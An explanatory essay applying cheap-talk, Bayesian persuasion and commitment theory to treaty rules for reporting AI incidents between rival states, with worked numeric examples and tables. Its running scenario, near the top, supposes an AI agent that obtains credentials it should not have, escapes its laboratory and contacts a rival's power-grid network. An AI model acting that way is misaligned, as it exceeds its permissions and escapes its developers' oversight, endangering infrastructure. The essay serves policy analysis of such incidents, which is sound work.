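# Precommitted disclosure rules as an alternative to discretionary warnings about AI incidents

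## Why a state might bind itself to report AI incidents

A disclosure rule is a policy that a state sets before an incident occurs, specifying what it will report and under what circumstances. Under such a rule for artificial intelligence, a government that learned of a dangerous event, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control, would have to notify another government even if officials thought it unwise at the time. The usual alternative is a discretionary warning, in which officials decide whether to say anything, and what to say, after they learn the facts.

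The choice became practical in September 2026, when the United States proposed to China a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, as ABC News reported in *Bessent* (2026). Within days the two governments agreed to set up a channel for such incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, quotes each government's published sentence about the channel, and neither sentence names an event that would require anyone to use the channel.

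Suppose a laboratory in state A finds that an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, has obtained credentials it should not have and is running on machines outside the laboratory. Some of its traffic goes to A's rival, state B, including to a few addresses that belong to the company that runs B's power grid. Nobody knows yet whether the agent can do anything there. The laboratory tells its own government.

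If state A decides case by case whether to warn state B about an AI incident, its officials have to debate each warning. The technology ministry may want to warn B at once, while the security service objects that a useful warning would reveal how A monitors its laboratories. Other officials may worry about upcoming trade talks, or expect engineers to contain the AI agent involved within hours, which would make the admission unnecessary. The debate may delay the warning, change its wording or prevent it altogether. B's officials can guess that such a debate took place, so if a warning arrives, they have to ask why A sent it and why it did so then.

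Now suppose that A and B had agreed a year earlier on a trigger, a condition that requires a notice. If an agent runs outside its developer's control for an hour and connects to machines in the other state, the home government must send a notice in a set form within two hours. A's officials still meet, but only to decide whether the facts meet the condition. B's officials know what sort of facts produce a notice, so they can also treat the absence of one as some evidence that no such incident has occurred.

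### What a warning does to the receiver's beliefs

A is the sender and B is the receiver. Suppose B's engineers have noticed odd traffic on the grid's control network and, before hearing from A, put the probability that a dangerous foreign agent is in the network at 5 percent. This is B's prior. B's posterior is its probability after it sees a report, or sees that no report came. B loses 1 unit by isolating the network, but averts a loss of 5 if the danger is real. Isolating is therefore worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeds 20 percent, which is B's action threshold. A message that leaves B's probability below 20 percent doesn't change what B does, however alarming the wording.

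Bayes' rule is easiest to follow by counting. Out of 1,000 nights with odd traffic, 50 are dangerous and 950 are harmless. If the trigger produces a notice on 90 percent of the dangerous nights and 10 percent of the harmless ones, B receives 45 correct notices and 95 false alarms. The posterior probability of danger after a notice is therefore 45/140, or 32 percent, and B isolates the network. The 860 nights without a notice include 5 dangerous ones, so the posterior on those nights is 5/860, or 0.6 percent.

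The table sets this beside two senders who use their discretion in different ways. All the figures are invented for illustration.

| How A decides | Notice if danger is real | Notice if it is not | B's posterior after a notice | B's posterior after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the trigger | 90% | 10% | 32% | 0.6% |
| Warns freely, to make B act | 90% | 60% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Warns reluctantly, to avoid blame | 30% | 2% | 44% | 3.6% |

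Because the sender who warns freely exaggerates, B ignores its warnings, including on the 45 nights when the danger is real. B believes the reluctant sender, but that sender warns on only 15 of the 50 dangerous nights. It conceals the danger on the other 35, and B does nothing.

A rule is not automatically better than discretion. If the trigger fired on more than about 180 of the 950 harmless nights, a notice would no longer lift B over its threshold for acting, and B would ignore the notices even though A followed the rule.

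### Cheap talk

If A simply tells the truth, B may not recognise it. Economists call messages cheap talk when the sender loses nothing by sending them, the receiver cannot check them and they bind nobody. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that every such situation has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the sender's words bear no relation to the facts, the receiver ignores them, and neither gains by changing behaviour alone. A's messages can inform B only if a better equilibrium also exists.

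The standard answer comes from the economists Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model the sender observes a number, the receiver does not, and the receiver's action affects both. They proved that the sender never conveys the exact number in equilibrium. It divides the range into intervals and reveals only which interval the number falls in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the proof and repaired them; the theorem stands.)

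Wolitzky's textbook version fits the grid case well enough. Let the severity of an incident lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood. B wants its response to equal the severity, while A wants a response that is larger by a fixed bias b. The cutoffs between intervals must then satisfy

θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b,

with the first cutoff at 0 and the last at 1. For b = 0.1 this allows two messages at most, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", to which B responds with the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. At a severity of exactly 0.3, A would like a response of 0.4, which lies halfway between the two. For anything milder, the stronger message would bring more of an overreaction than A wants, and that alone keeps A honest. If b shrinks to 0.01, seven messages become possible. At 0.25 or above A can convey nothing.

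The intervals are also wider for more severe incidents, which are the ones B would most like to tell apart. With b = 0.1, B cannot distinguish an incident of severity 0.35 from one of severity 0.95.

Rivals' interests may differ more than this. If a sender wants the receiver to take one particular action whatever the facts, such as shutting down a system, urging that action conveys nothing. Wolitzky lists this among the cases where every equilibrium is uninformative. The sender may still be able to convey something when the facts have more than one dimension. In an example from the same notes, a seller who always wants a sale can credibly say which of two goods is better, which raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, A might credibly tell B which of two networks the agent has reached, provided A does not care which one B isolates, even though B discounts everything A says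 about how serious the incident is.

Close allies may need no rule. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) studies reports that a sender has an incentive to keep close to an internal standard, such as an auditor's private risk score. When the two sides' interests nearly coincide, both do better with plain talk, because it is already precise and the private standard adds noise. When interests diverge moderately, a loose verbal label combined with a number tied to the standard does better than either alone. The interests of the United States and China hardly coincide that closely. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists mistrust and competition among the obstacles to an alert system.

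In a cheap talk model, the sender chooses its message after learning the facts. A sender can achieve more if it can commit beforehand to how its reports will depend on the facts, as in models of Bayesian persuasion.

### Exaggeration and concealment

Discretion tempts a sender both to conceal and to exaggerate, and theorists have largely modelled these temptations separately. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik sorts most of the earlier theory into models where the sender can withhold information but cannot lie, so the problem is concealment, and cheap-talk models where it can lie at will, so the problem is exaggeration.

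A state that exaggerates a danger does so to make its rival take some action, such as disconnecting a network, delaying a model or accepting an inspection. Even when a state is not exaggerating, the suspicion that it might be is enough to make its warnings less credible. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes Chinese observers who see a pattern in which Washington seeks guardrails when its technological lead is thin and tries to slow others down once it holds a strategic technology. An official who sees that pattern will discount an American warning about a dangerous model, even if it is true.

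Concealment is the more likely temptation in the grid case, because A's own laboratory is at fault. A report invites blame and exposes details such as the weakness that let the agent out and the monitoring that caught it. Some reporting rules for companies are evidently written to ease the fear of blame. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats a report as no admission of wrongdoing, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), and India's guidelines separate reports to a national incident database from any threat of penalty, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). But those companies report to an authority that can promise them leniency, while A reports to B, its rival, and no other state is in a position to promise A leniency.

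### A promise that is best to make and awkward to keep

A state could announce that it will always report AI incidents, but the best policy to announce may not be the best one to carry out when the time comes. Economists call this time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build there, and says it will not pay for dams. Once the houses are built, it is sensible to protect them. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams.

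Their general argument needs only two periods. Let S be the government's objective, x₁ what other people do early on, x₂ what they do later, and π₂ the policy that the government chooses in the later period. A government that plans everything at the start takes into account that expectations about π₂ shape x₁. A government that waits and then does its best treats x₁ as settled, and so drops from its calculation the term

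∂x₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁].

A government loses nothing by waiting only if this term is zero, meaning that early behaviour either does not depend on the expected policy or does not matter to the government. In the AI case, x₁ is how far B trusts A's notices and silences, and whether B offers the same in return. A cares about both, and both depend on what B expects A to do during an incident. But by the time an incident happens, B's trust is already set, and A's officials weigh the trade talks against the risk to another state's grid.

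Competent officials can still end up silent about AI incidents. Kydland and Prescott deny that their case for rules rests on policymakers being "stupid or evil". They recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see a departure, and institutions that make the rules slow to change, such as a two-year delay before new legislation takes effect. A legislature can impose such constraints on a central bank, but nobody has that authority over two rival states.

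The economist Thomas Schelling had reached the problem two decades earlier in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which later became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He examined how anyone can commit in advance to an act that they would rather not carry out when the time comes. Much of the essay concerns holding firm in a bargain, and a later part covers threats, but a pledge to report is a promise. Schelling's example of what makes promises believable is the legal "right" of companies to be sued. Nobody wants to be sued, but a firm that no court could hold to its word would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract. A government that accepts a reporting rule similarly takes on a liability so that others will believe it.

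Schelling's advice on threats partly applies to disclosure rules. Any loophole that the other side can see weakens the commitment, so the terms should leave as little room as possible for judgment. They should also depend on visible acts, even if that makes them somewhat arbitrary. For example, a threat might penalise carrying weapons instead of using them. The threshold "one hour outside the developer's control" is arbitrary in the same way, which makes it a better basis for a rule.

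Reputation deters A from exaggerating more than it deters A from concealing. A and B will deal with each other again, which gives A a reason to be honest, and Schelling calls the pledge of one's reputation a potent means of commitment, sometimes the only one. But the pledge works only if others can see the outcome. B can often check afterwards whether A exaggerated, but it never learns about an escape that A conceals successfully. Schelling also remarked that neither persons nor nations have any simple, universal way to take on such commitments.

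### Three arrangements that go by the name "mandatory"

People call a report mandatory under quite different arrangements, which differ in how much they leave for the two-in-the-morning meeting to decide.

A duty to report can leave judgment to the sender, for example by requiring a state to notify another of any "serious" incident. The sender decides what is serious, so any motive for keeping quiet is also a motive for judging that the incident was not serious. The same vagueness appears in domestic law. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, observe that the EU AI Act's phrase "serious harm to a person's health" presupposes a measurable threshold that AI developers do not have.

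A disclosure rule can also use a fixed list of events that must be reported. Gomez and colleagues take their model from the World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks, under which a state must report even a single case of smallpox. Their AI equivalent calls for immediate escalation when a system assists with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, when someone takes a model's weights (the files that contain the trained system), or when a developer loses control. They tried the full framework of eight criteria on ten incidents and classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The incident closest to the grid case, strategic misalignment by an autonomous agent, was classified only as an alert. A list removes much of the argument about how serious an incident is, but someone still has to decide whether messy facts match an entry.

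The choice of entries matters as much. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that many existing definitions of an incident, including the EU AI Act's, depend on harm that has already happened. Gomez and colleagues object that a developer may see the dangerous event but not the harm, because the harm occurs in someone else's systems. If a disclosure rule used such a definition, A would owe B a notice only after B's grid had failed.

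In the remaining arrangement, a monitoring device in the laboratory or a third-party inspector notifies B directly, so those meeting in A have nothing left to decide. Schelling gave the everyday examples of bank vaults with time locks and trucks with signs reading "Alarm and lock system not subject to the driver's control." A robber gains nothing by threatening a driver who doesn't control the lock, and a nervous minister would likewise gain nothing by pressuring A's officials, who couldn't stop the notice.

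The drawback of automatic reporting is that nobody can hold back a notice that everyone in A knows to be a false alarm. Gomez and colleagues also stress that a trigger depends on agreed definitions and on data that somebody holds. A device cannot report an escape that the laboratory's own logs fail to record. The device would also be on A's territory and use A's electricity, so B would have to believe that nobody in A will unplug it when it is needed.

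## What a fully binding reporting rule achieves in theory

Suppose B is certain that A will follow its disclosure rule, because nobody in A can unplug the device, edit the notice or hold it back. No state can offer quite that much certainty, but the case sets an upper limit on what A can gain by communicating with B. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) solves the general problem and shows that a sender who can commit in this way gains at least as much as in any other communication game.

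"Bayesian Persuasion", by Kamenica and Gentzkow, gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge puts the probability of guilt at 30 percent and convicts if it reaches 50 percent. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and the law obliges him to report the full outcome. An investigation that always uncovered the truth would bring convictions in 30 percent of cases. The prosecutor does better with a less accurate investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. The judge then convicts 60 percent of defendants, although she knows that 70 percent of all defendants are innocent.

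The prosecutor does not lie to the judge, who knows how he designed the investigation and weighs its result correctly. His advantage comes entirely from choosing the design, and a state that drafts its own disclosure rule has the same advantage.

### The envelope

In the model, A first announces a rule, which fixes the probability of each report in each possible situation. B sees the rule. Then the incident happens, A sends whatever report the rule requires, and B updates its beliefs and acts.

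Whatever reporting rule A chooses, Bayes' rule requires B's posteriors to average out to its prior. If B starts at 20 percent and some reports raise it to 50, other reports (or silence) must take it below 20, so that the average, weighted by how often each occurs, is still 20. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that any set of posteriors that meets this condition can come from some reporting rule, so A can ignore the wording of reports and choose among those sets directly.

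Let μ be B's probability of danger, and let v(μ) be A's payoff when B acts on that probability. If B's prior is μ₀, the most A can achieve is

V(μ₀) = max Σ τ(μ) v(μ), subject to Σ τ(μ) μ = μ₀,

where τ(μ) is how often the rule leaves B with the posterior μ.

This can be shown on a graph of v, with B's probability of danger on the horizontal axis. A rule with two possible reports picks out two points on the graph, and A's average payoff is the height of the straight line between them at the prior. V is the greatest height that any such line reaches there. Plotted for every prior, V is the concave envelope of v, which looks like a string pulled tight over the top of the graph. When the envelope is above the graph at the prior, A gains by committing to a rule that tells B something; otherwise, A does just as well by saying nothing.

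### A sender that wants precautions

Suppose A has an incentive to exaggerate. It wants B to take precautions whether or not an incident is dangerous, perhaps because they include pausing a model that competes with A's own. B thinks the incident is dangerous with probability 0.2. Precautions lower B's payoff by 1 but avert a loss of 2 if the incident is dangerous, so B takes them if the probability is at least 0.5. A's payoff is therefore 1 when B's probability is at least 0.5 and 0 when it is lower.

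With cheap talk, A gets nothing, because B ignores a sender that would urge precautions every time. If a binding rule made A report truthfully, B would take precautions in the 20 percent of cases that are dangerous, so A would get 0.2. The envelope at the prior is higher, at 0.4, because the line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) has a height of 2μ and the prior is μ = 0.2.

If 200 of 1,000 incidents are dangerous and the rest are harmless, the rule that achieves this has A send a notice for all 200 dangerous incidents and for 200 of the 800 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 25 percent. Half of the 400 notices are for dangerous incidents, so after a notice B puts the probability of danger at exactly 0.5 and acts. A sends no notice for the other 600 incidents, so B knows that they are all harmless.

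Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that the best rules for A generally have two properties. First, when B does what A likes least, B is certain of being right. If the rule ever kept A silent about a dangerous incident, A could send a notice instead and get more precautions. Second, when B does what A wants, B is only just willing to do it. If a notice left B 60 percent sure that an incident was dangerous, A could add false alarms until the figure fell to 50 percent.

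Such a finely balanced rule requires A to know B's action threshold. If the threshold were actually 55 percent, B would ignore every notice under the 25 percent rule and never take precautions. With a false alarm rate of 20 percent, B would take precautions in 36 percent of cases. A sender that is unsure of the threshold therefore has to leave a margin by sending fewer false alarms, which makes it somewhat more truthful than the simple model predicts.

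### A sender that wants calm

In the opposite case, concealment, A's own laboratory is at fault, and A wants B to stay calm whatever has happened. Suppose the probability of danger is 0.3. As in the grid case, going on guard has a cost of 1 and averts a loss of 5, so B goes on guard when the probability of danger exceeds 0.2.

Left without information, B is always on guard. Under full reporting it is calm in the 70 percent of cases that are harmless. A's best rule does better by keeping quiet about a good many dangers. Of 1,000 incidents, 300 are dangerous. A reports 125 of them and hides the other 175, which is about 58 percent. B then meets silence 875 times, and since 175 of those incidents are dangerous, its posterior is exactly 0.2. It stays calm 87.5 percent of the time. (The envelope here runs from the point (0.2, 1) down to (1, 0), and its height at 0.3 is 0.7/0.8.)

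Silence reassures B only because A had to send a notice in some of the dangerous cases. If A reports a share r of dangers and never raises a false alarm, B's probability of danger after silence is

0.3(1 − r) / [0.7 + 0.3(1 − r)].

If r is zero, the probability of danger given silence is 30 percent, the same as the prior, so B learns nothing from silence. If r is 5/12, or about 42 percent, that probability falls to 20 percent and B relaxes. If A reports everything, silence means there is no danger.

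A sender with discretion cannot get this benefit. On any particular night A would rather not send the notice, and B knows this, so B learns nothing from a night without one. A is better off being forced to send 125 notices, even though it would prefer to withhold each one at the time.

The same formula shows how much the rule's effect depends on detection. Suppose A honestly reports every danger it finds, but its laboratories find only 40 percent of dangers. B's probability of danger after silence is then slightly above 20 percent, so B stays on guard every night.

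### When the sender would rather tell everything

In both examples, A wants to blur the facts largely because B has only two actions to choose from. In contrast, consider the severity example from the previous section, where A wants a larger response than B does, by a fixed bias b. Cheap talk could convey only rough ranges of severity, or nothing if b was large. If A can bind itself, its best rule is to report the exact severity, however large b is.

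This follows from the same averaging constraint. B's response equals its estimate, and B's estimates average to the true mean under every rule, so A's choice of rule cannot raise the average response. Vague reporting only makes B's response less accurate, and A dislikes errors too. A's expected payoff is −b² minus the variance that remains in B's estimate. The b² term is the same under every rule, and full reporting removes the variance.

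Kamenica and Gentzkow found a similar pattern in an example about lobbying. A lobbyist's favourite policy is a weighted average of the socially best policy and a fixed target of his own. He commissions a study that reveals everything if the socially best policy has more than half the weight, and no study if it has less than half. His choice doesn't depend on how extreme his own target is.

A large conflict of interest therefore need not prevent a truthful rule, as long as the response A wants depends on the facts. A state that wants its rival to overreact somewhat to every incident, but more to serious ones than to minor ones, would willingly bind itself to report severity on a fine scale. It would not do so if it wanted the same drastic step every time.

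### Why the receiver should bargain over the rule

The table compares what each side gets in the two earlier examples. B's expected loss includes the cost of its measures and the damage it fails to prevent.

| Arrangement | Precautions, which A wants | B's loss | Calm, which A wants | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No informative reports | 0% | 0.4 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Truthful reporting of everything | 20% | 0.2 | 70% | 0.3 |
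| A's best binding rule | 40% | 0.4 | 87.5% | 1.0 |

Under A's best rule, B believes each report as much as it should but is no better off than if it had never heard from A. In the precautions example, B loses 0.4 on precautions, half of them unnecessary, which is exactly what it would have lost by ignoring the danger. In the other example, it loses 0.125 by being on guard and 0.875 to damage from the dangers that A hides. A rule can be credible without requiring A to be truthful, so B should care about what the rule requires as well as whether A will follow it.

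A takes the whole gain because it makes the only offer. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares the standard model to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can only accept or refuse. It argues that economists have not separated the sender's two advantages, knowing the facts and proposing first, and that proposing first accounts for most of the sender's leverage. A government negotiating a treaty can make proposals of its own, and it can always refuse to act on the other side's reports.

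If B can also bind itself, it can demand full disclosure. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that when both sides can commit fully, and one of the receiver's actions is always worst for the sender, full disclosure is always an equilibrium. The receiver promises to take that action unless the report removes all doubt. In the precautions example, B would announce that it will disregard notices under any rule that allows false alarms.

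This threat is quite believable against A's favourite rule, since B does equally well whether it heeds or ignores those notices. It is less believable against a rule with a 5 percent false alarm rate, because heeding those notices saves B 0.16 on average, which B would have to give up to punish A.

Bargaining between equals also leads to truthful reporting in these examples. Lin and colleagues propose using the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no agreement. If the agreement lets A raise false alarms in a share f of harmless cases, A gains 0.2 + 0.8f and B gains 0.2 − 0.8f. The product is 0.04 − 0.64f², which is largest when f is zero. In the other example, if the agreement lets A hide a share h of dangers, the product is (0.7 + 0.3h)(0.7 − 1.2h), which is also largest when h is zero.

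Lin and colleagues tested their theory by having language models play the games. Two of the five models they tried, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, came close enough to the known solutions of simpler games to qualify. In repeated persuasion games played by o3, the side whose proposal was accepted averaged 0.66 out of a possible 0.67 when the same side always proposed, and 0.49 when the sides took turns. This supports the claim about who proposes first, but the researchers had told the models to be rational and self-interested, and each result comes from 12 runs. The results are more a check of the theory's internal logic than evidence about governments.

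*Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) shows that when a sender's preferences do not depend on the facts, cheap talk is efficient only if the sender gets its favourite action with certainty. In both examples the sender never gets that action, so some other arrangement must help one side without hurting the other. Truthful reporting is one such arrangement, and it helps both sides.

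Beyond that point their interests conflict. Each extra false alarm gives A a precaution it wants and leaves B one unit worse off, so no false alarm rate between 0 and 25 percent is better for both sides than another rate in that range. *Persuasion and Welfare* (Doval and Smolin, 2021) studies information policies that affect many different people, and describes such a frontier as a natural candidate for the result of efficient bargaining. It traces the frontier by solving ordinary persuasion problems for a planner who gives the parties different weights each time. In the precautions example, a planner who gave B even slightly more weight than A would choose no false alarms, and one who gave A more weight would choose a rate of 25 percent.

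### When a promise adds nothing

Some senders do not need to bind themselves. If B already thought danger more likely than not, it would take precautions without hearing from A. If A and B wanted exactly the same thing, B could trust A's messages without a binding rule. And if their interests were exactly opposed, A would do best to reveal nothing, which it could do without a treaty.

Suppose a sender's preferences do not depend on the facts, and the possible facts and actions are finite in number. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) proved in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* that, for almost every prior, the sender either gets its favourite outcome by talk alone or strictly gains from commitment.

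Their argument uses the same graph as before. Without commitment, every message A sometimes sends must be worth the same to A, or it would always send the best one. A can therefore connect only points of equal height, with flat lines, whereas commitment also allows sloping lines. The flat lines produce a lower curve, the quasiconcave envelope, and the gap between the two curves is the value of commitment. In the two examples, v has a single step, so flat lines add nothing and commitment is worth the full 0.4 in one and 0.875 in the other.

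Talk can achieve something when the listener has three possible actions. Lipnowski and Ravid describe a think tank advising a lawmaker on two reforms. Exactly one reform is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker keeps the status quo unless he is at least 75 percent sure that a particular reform is good. The think tank values the status quo at 0, the first reform at 1 and the second at 2, regardless of which reform is good.

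The think tank cannot simply tell the truth, because it would always be tempted to recommend the second reform, its favourite. But it can make that recommendation less credible by also giving it in a third of the cases where the first reform is the good one. The lawmaker's confidence in the recommendation then drops to exactly 75 percent, and he follows it only half the time. Both recommendations are now worth 1 to the think tank, so it has no reason to misuse either. With commitment, it would get 5/3.

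It is doubtful how far two governments could rely on such a balance. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) finds that with two possible states of the world, the best payoff from talk survives if the sender's wishes depend slightly on the facts. But it also cites a result by Diehl and Kuzmics that in a related class of games, no informative equilibrium survives if the receiver is even slightly unsure what the sender wants. Rival governments are usually more uncertain than that about each other's aims.

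Kamenica and Lin (2024) proved in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* that, with finitely many facts and actions and leaving aside exceptional coincidences, a sender benefits from commitment exactly when a committed sender would do better by randomising. So if a rule that assigns one definite report to each situation is already the best possible, A would follow it without any promise.

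To see why, suppose a clean rule is optimal and B strictly prefers its response to each report. If A would rather send a different report in some situation, A could have written the rule to send that report there with some tiny probability. B's responses would not have changed, and A would have gained. Since the rule was already optimal, no such situation exists, so A is never tempted to break it.

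It matters here that severity has a finite number of levels. If severity were on a continuous scale, A's best rule would be to report it exactly, but A would still be tempted to overstate it each time, because even a small change in the report would change B's response.

Kamenica and Lin point out that a policy can randomise without a lottery, so randomising may be less implausible in a treaty than it sounds. In their example, a school that benefits from committing to a grading policy ideally gives different grades to students who are alike in every respect that matters to the school or to employers. A disclosure rule could do the same by requiring notices from one laboratory but not from another just like it, or only for incidents on certain dates. If A proposes a trigger that depends on features unrelated to danger, B has reason to suspect that A is setting the false alarm rate.

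Commitment is still valuable when randomising is banned. Kamenica and Lin observe that a prosecutor limited to clean rules would choose full disclosure and win 30 percent of cases, compared with none under cheap talk. By the same reasoning, a state that could sign only clean rules would choose truthful reporting in both examples above. It would get precautions 20 percent of the time in one and calm 70 percent of the time in the other. Truthful reporting also gives B its best outcome in the table.

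Commitment is also useful in most of the cases the theory covers. Kamenica and Lin calculated that it has no value in close to one quarter of all possible combinations of preferences when there are two actions and many possible facts, and in only 1/27 when there are three actions. These are proportions of abstract possibilities, and pairs of rival states may not be typical.

### Evidence in place of a promise

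A may not need to promise anything if it can prove what it says, for example with logs that it cannot forge. Kamenica and Gentzkow themselves showed that a weaker form of commitment can be enough. If B knows exactly what A's monitoring looks for, and A can withhold results but not falsify them, the possible outcomes are the same as if A had to report everything. On this account, a treaty could publicly specify the monitoring and let A decide what to report, provided the evidence is sound.

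Evidence helps A less if B does not control or observe the monitoring. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, Titova and Zhang (2025) study a sender that already knows the facts and may make any true statement, however vague. This sender can do as well as it would under commitment only if some optimal rule is clean and never leaves the sender worse off than proving the truth would. The prosecutor's best rule fails this test because it treats innocent defendants differently at random.

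The two examples here also fail it. A sender that wants precautions can prove danger when it exists but has no proof to offer in harmless cases, so it gets precautions 20 percent of the time. A sender that wants calm can prove safety in 70 percent of cases, and B treats a lack of proof as a sign of danger. A and B each get exactly what truthful reporting would give them. B should prefer hard evidence to A's favourite binding rule.

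That advantage shrinks when incidents come in many varieties. Titova and Zhang proved that if the facts vary continuously and the receiver has two actions, the sender can always get the full commitment payoff using only verifiable statements. It no longer needs to randomize, because it can sort harmless incidents by their details. In the precautions example, A could define a category that contains every dangerous incident and a quarter of the harmless ones, such as "an agent contacted a foreign network". Whenever an incident fits, A proves that it fits and says no more. B then puts the probability of danger at 50 percent and takes precautions, so A again gets precautions in 40 percent of cases, with every statement true. A broad entry on a fixed list of reportable events can therefore have the same effect as deliberate false alarms, so B has reason to bargain for narrow entries.

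A may also look for more evidence and show only the part that helps it. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) analyses a sender that tests in private, reveals whichever results it likes and promises nothing. The receiver does not know how many tests the sender could run. The sender can still get the full payoff it would get if it could commit, provided that it can always run at least one test and the receiver has a response to unexpected disclosures that is bad enough for the sender.

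In their example, a seller's product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a buyer needs to be 75 percent sure it is good. Say the seller can run one test half the time, two tests a quarter of the time, and so on. Each test passes every good product and 20 percent of bad ones. The seller runs all the tests it can and shows the buyer only one pass, if it gets any. Taken at face value, a pass would make the buyer 83 percent sure, but the buyer allows for failures the seller may be hiding and arrives at 75 percent, which is just enough.

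*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) reaches a less favourable result. In its model, a sender publicly commits to one investigation and can then run others privately. The sender gets less than its full commitment payoff in every equilibrium if the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many more investigations the sender could run, and if selective disclosure after the public result could improve the receiver's response.

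In their illustration, the receiver can respond with 0, 2 or 3, and the sender always wants the highest number. The receiver chooses 2 when the probability of good news is between one third and two thirds, and 3 when it is higher. At a probability of one half, the sender would like to investigate further and reveal the answer only if it is good, which would raise some responses from 2 to 3 without risking a lower one. But the receiver anticipates this and becomes suspicious when no further news arrives.

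The two papers differ mainly in what the receiver may believe after an unexpected disclosure. Arieli and Stewart's main result allows any belief, while Dai and colleagues require beliefs that fit the evidence. When Arieli and Stewart add a similar requirement, they need a further condition. If the sender's preferences do not depend on the facts, this condition is equivalent to the one in Dai and colleagues.

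Neither two-action example above has this problem, since every report either gets A what it wants or leaves B certain. The problem would arise if B could take partial precautions, such as isolating one substation before the whole grid. A might then follow its notice with whichever forensic findings made the incident look worse, or milder, and B would wonder what else A's investigators had found. Dai and colleagues show that the problem disappears if B knows how many investigations A can run, because A can then account for all of them. A reporting agreement could help by requiring each side to register its investigations before it knows the results.

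Medicine already has precommitted disclosure rules. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite the advance registration of clinical trials as an especially clear case of commitment. But Dai and colleagues cite a study of 4,209 trials whose sponsors were legally required to submit results in 2018 and 2019. Only 40.9 percent of those trials met the one-year deadline.

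## What happens when the promise to follow the rule is doubted

B has no reason to expect a rival government to comply more reliably than those trial sponsors did, so it has to allow for the chance that A's leaders overrode the rule that night.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models that chance as a commitment probability, χ. A first announces a rule. With probability χ, the report follows the rule whatever A's leaders want. Otherwise, the leaders learn the facts and choose the report themselves. B knows χ but cannot tell from a report which of the two happened. When χ is 1, A is fully bound, and when it is 0, everything A says is cheap talk.

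### How much doubt an alarm can survive

In the precautions example, B puts the probability of danger at 20 percent and acts at 50 percent. A wants it to act every time, so whenever A's leaders have a free hand, they send a notice. The most the rule can do to offset this is to require a notice for real dangers only. Out of 1,000 incidents, all 200 dangerous ones then produce a notice, and so does a share 1 − χ of the 800 harmless ones. B acts as long as the false notices do not outnumber the true ones:

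800(1 − χ) ≤ 200, so χ ≥ 0.75.

If the probability that A follows the rule is 0.75, B takes precautions 40 percent of the time, as it would under A's best binding rule. At 0.74, there are 208 false notices for every 200 true ones, so B's posterior probability that a notice is true falls to 49 percent. B then ignores every notice, and the share of the time it takes precautions drops from 40 percent to zero.

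Above the threshold, A compensates for B's doubts by writing a stricter rule. If χ is 0.9, the leaders' meddling alone causes false alarms in 10 percent of harmless cases. The rule can then require a false alarm in only one harmless case in six, compared with one in four if B fully trusted A. B still receives the same mixture of true and false notices, so the stricter rule leaves B no better off.

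### How much doubt silence can survive

In the concealment example, B puts the probability of danger at 30 percent and stays calm only at 20 percent or below. Leaders with a free hand now keep quiet. Suppose the rule requires a notice for every danger. Of 1,000 incidents, 300 are dangerous, and A hides a share 1 − χ of them among the 700 harmless ones. Silence still reassures B if A hides no more than 175:

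300(1 − χ) ≤ 175, so χ ≥ 5/12, or about 0.42.

This is the share of dangers that A reported under its best binding rule. B's calculation is the same whether the rule allows A to withhold the other notices or A breaks the rule by withholding them.

The two thresholds differ because of B's prior belief about danger. If danger has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p). An alarm works if 1 − χ is no more than the prior odds divided by the odds at B's action threshold. For silence, the fraction is inverted. So the rarer B thinks danger is, the less doubt it takes to make an alarm worthless. If B thinks danger has a probability of 1 percent and acts at 50 percent, A's alarms are worthless unless χ is at least about 0.99. Silence works in that case without any commitment, because B's prior is already below the action threshold.

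Detection errors reduce how much doubt about the promise the rule can tolerate. On the grid nights of the opening example, a perfect trigger would need a commitment probability of 0.79, while the imperfect trigger described there would need 0.90.

The table supposes that a treaty obliges A to report everything truthfully, and that A's leaders do as they like in the remaining cases.

| Commitment probability | B takes precautions, which A wants | B's loss | B stays calm, which A wants | B's loss |
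|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.20 | 70% | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 28% | 0.28 | 73% | 0.42 |
| 0.75 | 40% | 0.40 | 77.5% | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0.40 | 82% | 0.78 |
| 5/12 | 0% | 0.40 | 87.5% | 1.00 |
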